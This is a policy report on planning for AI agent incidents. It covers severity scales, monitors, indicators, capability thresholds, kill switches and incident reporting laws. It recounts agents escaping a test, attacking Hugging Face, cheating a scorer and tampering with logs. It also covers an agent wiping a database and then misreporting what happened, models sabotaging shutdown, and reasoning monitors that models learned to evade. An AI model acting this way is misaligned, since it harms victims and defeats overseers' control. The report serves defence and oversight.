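The attack on Hugging Face was Level 3, because agents gained access to another organisation's systems. The scale would have been most useful before the attack. The agents' internet access made the incident at least Level 2 by the time of the 27 June alert, so an incident lead with authority to suspend the test would have taken over from the on-call staff. When the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package server, the incident reached Level 3, but the scale could have helped only if someone had noticed that they were back online. The case also makes the scale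 look more useful than it is, because anyone designing one now knows what happened next.

Reasonable planners would disagree about the severity level of a case from Gomez and colleagues' test. A coding agent proposed a change to a software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the volunteer and publicly targeted them. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. One planner might choose Level 1, because the harm fell on a single person and a website can block an account. Another might choose Level 3, because the responders knew of nobody who could stop the agent, and it might open another account.

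The rules above give Level 3. Gomez and colleagues' criteria produced an "alert", the middle of their three outcomes, which calls for sharing information or offering support. Starting at Level 3 does little harm if it happens rarely, and responders can lower the level once they find the operator. But if such cases became common, senior staff would soon stop taking Level 3 calls seriously, and the planner who preferred Level 1 would have the better argument.

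### Common planning mistakes

After a dramatic incident, planners tend to prepare for a repeat. The July attack would be a poor basis for a whole plan, because other agents may hide better or run where their developer cannot reach them. Planners also cannot expect to predict the next incident. Wasil and colleagues did not include a scenario in which agents attacked another company to cheat on a test, although one of their scenarios did include a system that might hack its way out of its research environment. Their instructions to halt the system, secure the weights and call in experts would still have been useful in July 2026. A scenario that never happens can still be worth including for the preparations it prompts.

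Planning only for the extreme case is also a mistake. A company that relied only on the scenarios of Gruetzemacher or of Stix and colleagues would have no instructions for the wiped database. Its staff would also get no practice with the plan, because they would never have a reason to use it.

Some severity schemes depend on a diagnosis that nobody on duty can make in the first hour of an incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, and their criteria for Level 4 include evidence of strategic concealment and three or more indicators in a single case. They modelled the levels on tools such as national terrorism threat levels, which describe the general state of a risk. Analysts can assess such criteria over months.

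Gruetzemacher's distinction between adversarial and accidental causes is just as hard to apply quickly. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent in the July attack "wasn't trying to break things", which suggests an accident, but the attempts to tamper with logs look more adversarial. The outside investigators' account of the agents' motives came far too late to guide the response.

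Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident. They note that the international health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Responders should stop the system as fast as they would in an accident, without waiting to learn the cause. The cause still matters when they decide whether it is safe to restart, and until they know it, they should be as cautious as if the system were working against them.

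## Monitoring and early-warning indicators

Responders can assign a severity level only after someone notices that an agent is misbehaving. The developer is usually best placed to notice because it can see the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but in July 2026 Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. A plan therefore needs to cover what each organisation can observe and which observations it must act on.

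### Who can see what

The developer has four main sources of information about an agent. Action logs record the commands it ran and the tools it used. Credential records show which accounts it used and whether it had permission to use them. Network traffic shows which other computers it contacted. Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text in which many models work through a problem before acting.

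Reasoning traces can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that models often wrote that they intended to cheat on a task, and that a second language model could flag this. But when OpenAI penalised models for such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A developer that wants to use the traces as an alarm should therefore avoid training the model on what they reveal. A trace that shows no sign of trouble is also only weak evidence that the agent is safe. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in each model, during training and before deployment.

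Nobody can read millions of traces, so developers automate most of the work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the system that OpenAI published on 29 October. Classifiers that need little computing power look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Human responders see only the cases that may require them to intervene. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, this kind of monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for OpenAI's most capable training runs.

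A deployer sees what an agent does in the deployer's own systems, and knows its own business better than the developer does. A bank, for example, can tell whether a large transfer at three in the morning is normal. But the deployer may not see the agent's full reasoning, because the developer may show customers only a summary. The deployer's alarms should therefore rely mainly on actions, credentials and network traffic.

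Cloud providers record who rents their computers, how heavily the customer uses them and how much data leaves them. These records could show that someone is running a large model on a server where nobody expected one, though usually not what the model is doing. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources.

Outside victims see the effects, such as a stolen password in use, but often cannot tell whose agent is responsible or whether an AI is involved. They may still be the first to raise the alarm. OpenAI wrote in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it expects such attacks to become more common as models get better at hacking.

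Governments have the least direct view of warning signs. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed five sources of information for the US government: interviews with developers' staff, government tests of models, formal reports from companies, whistleblowers, and public information such as online forums and hardware purchases. They suggested monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers, because researchers are often the first to notice an unexpected ability. These interviews could reveal a risk that grows over several months, but would not detect an attack that takes a day. Most of the other sources also depend on companies or their employees choosing to share information. In 2024, for example, developers decided for themselves whether government testers could examine unreleased models.

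### Three blind spots

Before a model's release, outsiders can observe almost nothing about it, and the developer may not be monitoring it either. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July. The alert of 27 June came from a tool that looked for suspicious activity in the research environment. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations, all reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns from rewards) for its most advanced models, and its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This addresses the gap at OpenAI, but governments and other companies still depend on OpenAI to tell them what it finds.

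Internal use becomes riskier when developers use AI systems to build the next ones. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a system whose goals differ from its developer's could pass those goals on to its successors. A system that conceals its intentions is hard to identify, so a developer might use one for research without knowing it. The map describes possible paths to loss of control without estimating how likely they are, but these paths are still a good reason to monitor a research agent at least as closely as a commercial product.

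Open-weight models are a second gap in monitoring. Anyone can modify a downloaded copy and run it privately, so the developer receives no logs and cannot add monitoring later. Only the victims, or the cloud provider if the user rents computers, might notice a problem, so a government that relies on developers' reports would have no warning.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025 in which models' reasoning often showed that they recognised a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. A developer should therefore treat the rate of misbehaviour in tests as a minimum and keep monitoring after release.

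### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they try to predict an attack by a country whose plans they cannot see. During the Cold War, US analysts developed a practice called indications and warning. They listed the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and watched for them. Each step on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication. This distinction keeps analysts from confusing what they fear with what they have observed. An indication can also trigger a response that officials agreed on beforehand.

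Tkeshelashvili and colleagues applied this practice to AI in February 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They drew up seven indicators from four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, interviews with experts, and two tabletop exercises. They name observable signs for five of the indicators but describe only the behaviour for the other two, manipulation and self-preservation, so the signs for those two in the table below are illustrations. They give no error rates, so the last two columns are judgements.

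| Indicator | What would count as an observation | Ordinary explanation | How well it separates danger from malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming: pursuing other goals while appearing to obey | Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces; invented justifications | A logging fault; a model explaining its own behaviour badly | Poorly, unless logs also show a hidden action |
| Manipulation of people or other AI systems | An agent singles out trusting users and presses them for access or approval | Flattery learned from user ratings | Poorly |
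| Deception | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or mislead some kinds of user | Factual error; random variation | Poorly, unless the agent demonstrably had the right information |
| Self-preservation | An agent disables a shutdown script or resists replacement | An agent removing an obstacle to its task | Well |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, attempts to copy data out | Badly configured permissions; a software update | Well, if someone has written down what the agent may use |
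| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal in training | Failure in new settings after success in training; a target met by harmful means | Software used outside the conditions it was built for | Poorly |
| Model and behaviour drift | A gradual decline in truthfulness or obedience; unrecorded changes to the model | An update by the developer; a change in users | Poorly for gradual decline, well for unrecorded changes |

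Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most useful indicator for a duty officer. The list of resources an agent may use sets a clear limit, and ordinary security logs show when the agent exceeds it, so nobody has to interpret the model's motives. The agents' use of the internet and of stolen credentials in 2026 would have counted as unauthorised acquisition.

Self-preservation is also a strong indicator. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examined whether models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In some other runs, the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, which reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models. The models may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task, which would be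 closer to a malfunction than to a wish to survive, but an agent that disables its shutdown mechanism is an emergency in either case.

Goal misgeneralisation is much less useful as a warning sign. In one clear example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, because it had learned the wrong goal. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security weaknesses in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Treating insecure code as a sign of approaching loss of control would put almost every software company on permanent alert.

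The wiped production database shows how hard it is to establish deception. The coding agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told staff that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read the case as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The fake records are hard to explain as a slip, but the false claim about restoring the data may have been an ordinary error, since language models often make wrong statements with confidence. To show that the claim was deceptive, investigators would need evidence in the logs that the agent knew the data was recoverable.

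The same case exposes a weakness in the institute's warning levels. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. The loss of a single database seems to fit Level 2. However, according to the paper, the case also involved three or more indicators, strategic concealment and measurable harm, which are all criteria for Level 4, "severe". The only Level 4 criterion it did not meet was "widespread production incidents", and the wording does not make clear whether a case must meet every criterion.

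By February 2026 all seven behaviours had already appeared in experiments or in real use, so an alarm triggered by any single sighting would go off constantly. An organisation needs to track how often they occur instead. For example, it could record how many times per million runs its agents try to exceed their permissions, and investigate when the number rises. However, nobody has shown that an increase in these behaviours comes before loss of control, and researchers don't know which steps a system would have to take first.

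### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

An indicator shows what an AI system is doing, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it could do, as measured in tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that set out when they must strengthen their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

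Two of these areas, self-improvement and cybersecurity, are relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. Cybersecurity matters because an agent that can find weaknesses in software may be able to leave its test environment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can discover unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

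OpenAI made weaker commitments about the abilities most closely tied to loss of control. In 2025 it listed long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests as "research categories". It was still developing ways to measure these abilities and had not attached the High and Critical commitments to them. A model could therefore become much better at copying itself without crossing a threshold that obliged OpenAI to act.

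"Cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is a good trigger for a readiness plan because the developer has to act while test results are still uncertain. In August 2026, early tests of OpenAI's Astra model were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability, so it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

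In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the threshold and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the pause. Astra played no part in that attack, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical, its highest threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face therefore came from models below that threshold, and a plan that waited for a model to reach it would have started too late.

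Vague wording can also make a threshold useless. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model with High cyber capability. Safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which this model had not shown. The agents in the July attack reportedly worked independently for days, which seems to meet the condition. But long-range autonomy was one of the research categories without a fixed threshold, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge who was right.

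OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its standards.

Google DeepMind's framework addresses loss of control more directly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the company updated it in September 2025 to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

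The main commitment in Anthropic's policy was once a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders might have counted on such a pause. Because a company can rewrite its framework when it chooses, governments and deployers should set their own thresholds.

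### Why most alarms will be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, one of which is a real attempt to escape. The monitor detects 99 per cent of real events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs. It will detect the real event on 99 days out of 100, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless runs every day, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be real.

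If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to find one real event a day. These reviewers will be tempted to dismiss alerts without looking closely, because almost every alert is false.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table shows daily averages when the developer runs every alert through a second check with the same error rates as the first.

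| | Real events | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 999,999 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 0.99 | About 1,000 |
| Still flagged after an independent second check | 0.98 | About 1 |
| Still flagged if half the false alarms also fool the second check | 0.98 | About 500 |

With an independent check, about half of the remaining alerts are real and one person can investigate them all, but the two checks together miss about two real events in 100 instead of one. The last row shows the results when the checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two language models that read the same transcript might misunderstand it in the same way. A network log is a better check on a reasoning trace because it comes from a different source. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* makes a similar point about military intelligence: several reports derived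 from one event do not confirm one another.

OpenAI's monitoring system also works in stages. Its initial classifiers allow some false alarms so that they miss fewer real events, and later stages filter out the false alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers do not flag for further review. With the invented figures above, this sample would produce about 50 extra false alarms a day and catch an extra real event only once in five or six years. The sample is still useful because it tests the classifiers. If they were missing half of all real events, the sample would catch one about every 40 days, and the developer would learn that the classifiers were much worse than it believed.

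A false alarm in the US missile warning system shows the value of independent checks when time is very short. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass missile attack entered the live computer system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. According to the Defense Department's explanation to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Some of their data also went directly to other command posts, where officers noticed within a minute that it contradicted the warning. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. Air defence aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off by mistake, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

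*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, explains that the checks were independent because the satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars tracked the missile itself. The system also brought in senior people in stages. In 1979 duty officers held 1,622 first-stage conferences to assess warning data, 78 of them about possible threats to North America. Only two cases reached a second-stage conference, and none reached the third stage, which would have included the president.

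Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that the events of 1979 were reassuring overall, but he was judging his own department's system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false reports of missiles on two days, and bomber crews started their engines both times. Hart and Goldwater found that staff again recognised the error within minutes, but they noted an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

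The military then changed both the equipment and the rules. NORAD had been testing its communication lines with messages formatted like real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos, so NORAD switched to a different format for tests. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert its bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, they usually had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first.

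Cross-checking is harder for AI than for missiles because an agent with administrator access may be able to change the logs on its own machine, whereas a missile cannot alter the radar that tracks it. Data from at least one of the two sources being compared should therefore be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

### The time budget

Even an accurate warning is useless if it arrives too late. Detection, decision and action must together take less time than the incident takes to spread. Detection time runs from the start of the incident, which may be long before the first alert.

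OpenAI reported that its monitoring system flagged an agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes during a training run in September, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The company also reported that when it replayed the recorded activity from the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

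For the final step, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job loses its permission and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no research job can use a model.

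If a responder needed an hour to decide, the alert, the wait for a reviewer, the decision and the stop would take about 94 minutes in the replay, well within the 30 hours available. OpenAI supplied all the measured times, and the replay was an easy test because the company already knew what the agents had done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent results for Control Room or the number of false alerts that led to a stop. The research process may also keep running after the model stops, so responders still have to check what the agent left behind.

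The decision is usually the step that most needs shortening. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to the first stop. Control Room would have made little difference to that delay, because its 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order.

Some incidents leave no time for a human decision. If interacting agents can exhaust a company's cash in ten minutes, detecting the problem after 15 minutes is too late, and only an automatic circuit breaker can stop the payments in time.

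Automatic stops also have to allow for false alarms. In the example above, a monitor that paused every run it flagged would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs a day. That is acceptable for research jobs, which can restart after a short delay, but interrupting agents that manage hospital equipment could hurt someone. The hospital needs a second check that works within seconds, or a safe manual procedure that takes over during the pause.

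### How to write a threshold that binds

A threshold is binding only if staff can tell when it applies and what they must then do. It should specify an indicator, a value, an owner, an action and a deadline. The thresholds below are examples, and an organisation would need to adjust the values and deadlines to its own systems.

| Indicator | Value | Owner | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
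| Connection from a test environment to an unapproved outside address | One | Incident lead on duty | Suspend the whole test | 15 minutes after the alert |
| Use of a credential that nobody issued to the agent | One | On-call security engineer | Pause the agent and revoke the credential | 10 minutes after the alert |
| Failure of a stop command | One | Incident lead on duty | Disconnect the machines and raise the severity level | 5 minutes after the failure |
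| Attempts to exceed permissions, per million runs | Twice the average of the previous four weeks | Head of safety | Stop new runs of the model until someone finds the cause | 24 hours after the count |
| Tests for dangerous cyber capability | Testers cannot rule out the highest level | Chief executive | Pause all work that lacks the stronger safeguards | The same day |

The first of these would have applied at OpenAI in late May, when an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet. The incident lead would have had to suspend the run without first deciding how serious the matter was. The right value is easy to pick in hindsight, and a limit of one connection would also stop some tests because of harmless configuration errors. Those interruptions are acceptable in a test of hacking ability with the safeguards switched off.

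The owner should be a role staffed at all hours, with a named deputy. If neither responds by the deadline, the action should happen automatically wherever that is safe. The plan also has to specify who may grant an exception. That person should not be the manager whose project the pause would delay, and should record the reason for the exception and its expiry date.

Each threshold must be based on something the organisation already measures. "Long-range autonomy" can't be used as a threshold until someone defines it, for example as the number of hours an agent has worked without human input. Staff should also record how often each threshold causes a false alarm. If the incident lead has to suspend harmless tests every week, people may start to ignore the alerts, so the organisation should change the threshold or add a second check, as Strategic Air Command did in 1980.

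## Reporting an incident and passing it upward

A threshold is useful only if the person who sees an agent cross it tells someone with the authority to act. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI saw that agents were using a shared server as a message board and advised that the test could continue. A plan needs to specify who tells whom, what each message contains, and who can send it without asking for approval.

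### From the first observer to the national crisis centre

The reporting chain below uses the four severity levels introduced earlier. The times are examples, and an organisation would have to shorten them where the law requires faster reporting.

| Recipient | Who may send the message without permission | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Anyone, including contractors and outsiders | At once | What they saw, when, and on which system |
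| Incident lead | On-call responder | Within 15 minutes, from Level 2 | Severity level, what is still unknown, what the responder has stopped |
| Chief executive and a named board member | Incident lead | Within an hour, from Level 3 | Whether the agents are still running, who is affected, which decisions are needed, the next legal deadline |
| Affected organisations | Incident lead | Within an hour of identifying them, even if the link is only suspected | Accounts, addresses and credentials the agents used, with times, and a contact who answers at night |
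| Regulator | Incident lead | Within 24 hours, from Level 3 | The legal minimum, and whether the incident is continuing |
| National crisis centre | Incident lead or chief executive | At once, at Level 4 or if lives are in danger | Services at risk, whether anyone can stop every copy, what help is needed |

Lawyers and press officers should receive copies and may improve the wording, but they should not be able to hold a message back. They often have good reasons to wait for more facts, so the board has to rule out such delays before an incident occurs.

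An on-call responder who dismisses an alert should also send the incident lead a line explaining why. In the June case, this would have brought the message board to a second person's attention two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The message to affected organisations can be short. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials, which Hugging Face could do without knowing why the agents had attacked. A deployer should also tell the model's developer, which can check whether other customers have the same problem.

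Outsiders also need a way to contact a developer about an incident. When Hugging Face published, its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server but had not traced it to OpenAI. California requires developers to publish a means of contacting them, and New York and Illinois will require large developers to file three named contacts with the state. Neither requirement guarantees an answer at night or on weekends, so a plan should include a phone number that is staffed at all hours.

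### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three laws cover "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

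The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission published a form for doing so in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. These developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

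The state columns below follow the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The Illinois definitions come from the General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The EU column is based on summaries of the Code in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and by the law firm BCLP. The EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

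| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
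| Loss of control named | Yes, but not defined | Yes, but not defined | Yes, but not defined | As a risk to assess, not as a type of incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware |
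| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate tier in the summaries |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None in the Code; under the Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

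The state penalties apply only to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. The California bill originally set a maximum penalty of $10 million, but an amendment reduced it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

All four regimes put the duty to report on the developer, so a hospital that runs someone else's model has no duty under them. The AI Act will separately require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The three state laws don't require a developer to tell the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this, but a plan should include the message to victims regardless.

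### Most incidents of 2026 would probably not have qualified

The state definitions are poorly suited to early warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* justifies reporting by governments' need to intervene before an incident becomes catastrophic, but loss of control becomes reportable only when it has killed or injured someone. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, and the developer has to report it only once harm has resulted. A model that had copied itself to rented servers and done nothing else would meet neither condition.

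The exception is the clause on deception, which does not require any harm and is the only one that might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and some produced falsified records. But lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and whether the agents' behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The clause also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this exclusion probably would not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. The agents' access to the Medicare portal would be even harder to fit into the definition.

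The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the July attack better, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. An organisation shouldn't use any of these definitions as its internal trigger. In the chain above, the regulator hears of every Level 3 incident, which would include the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the start of the clock matters more than its length

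In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents accessed the portal on 18 June, OpenAI became aware of it on an unknown day in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The table shows what the reporting deadlines would have been, depending on which event starts the reporting period, if every regime had been in force and had required the access to be reported to the Australian government.

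| Rule | Clock starts at the access, 18 June | Clock starts at discovery, if on 1 August | Clock starts at discovery, if on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, infrastructure (2 days) | 20 June | 3 August | 2 September |
| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | 21 June | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 23 June | 6 August | 5 September |
| California (15 days) | 3 July | 16 August | 15 September |

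Cutting the deadline from 15 days to two would make the report due 13 days earlier. Counting from the access itself instead of its discovery would make it due 44 to 74 days earlier, but every deadline would then pass before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. The actual notice on 10 September would have met California's deadline if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August, but it would have missed the other three deadlines regardless of the discovery date.

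The third possible starting point is confirmation, but the Hugging Face case shows how late that could make a report. A 72-hour deadline counted from the first alert on 27 June would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI established that its agents were involved, the deadline would have been 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. A company can also postpone confirmation by investigating slowly.

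Illinois has the clearest rule, because the reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York adds a second starting point, when the developer determines that there was an incident. Since reasonable belief normally comes first, a developer might argue that it can wait for the determination. California's "discovering" could mean discovering the event or discovering that it meets the legal definition.

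Even people close to the legislation have wrongly described the reporting period as starting when the incident occurs. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, told the radio station Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents within 72 hours of their occurring.

The reporting deadline should run from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, with separate requirements for monitoring. Counting from the incident itself would penalise companies that monitor their agents badly, but a company that discovered an old incident would already have missed the legal deadline, and would have a reason to keep quiet.

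### The American system under design

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, on 4 October 2026. Its duties include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and system failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, a month after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the force commissioned studies of three areas of risk at its first meeting, including the control and accountability of models. Both outlets are conservative and sympathetic to the administration.

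Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he wants a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response. His example was a test in which agents from Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems. This incident falls far below the thresholds in the state laws, so a federal reporting duty would have to be much broader to cover it.

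The force has also told Axios that reporting and fixing such incidents is a national security duty and not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays the Axios story and notes that it mentions no way of checking compliance and no sanctions. No rule or draft seems to have followed by the end of November, and companies still decided for themselves what to report. A developer therefore cannot yet write a federal deadline into its plan.

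A federal system could eventually simplify the state duties. All three state laws let developers comply by following a federal rule or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also required independent audits.

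### Mandatory or voluntary, confidential or public

Developers reported some incidents in 2026 that the state laws probably did not cover. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. But when reporting is voluntary, the developer decides when to report, and in the Medicare case OpenAI knew for at least ten days before it did so. A legal duty to report is therefore justified for serious incidents, where delay harms the victim most.

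Confidentiality makes a reporting duty easier to accept. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature explained that publishing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response. But confidentiality also means that other organisations learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers and the governor may see Californian reports, but possibly with trade secrets removed. The public gets only anonymised totals, which the states publish once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

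An annual total doesn't help an operator that needs to block a stolen credential tonight. To solve this, the recipient of a report can keep the full report confidential but immediately pass on the technical details that other organisations need to protect themselves, without naming the sender. The state laws let officials share reports with other parts of government, but don't require them to issue such a warning.

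### Near misses

A near miss, such as the OpenAI agents' escape to the internet in May, can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. The state laws would not have required OpenAI to report that escape unless the clause on deception applied.

Requiring an immediate report of every near miss would be excessive, because most will have harmless explanations. A monthly summary of their number and type would be enough for most purposes, but developers would need to give immediate notice of any near miss that another developer could be about to repeat. California already requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Near misses could go into the same document.

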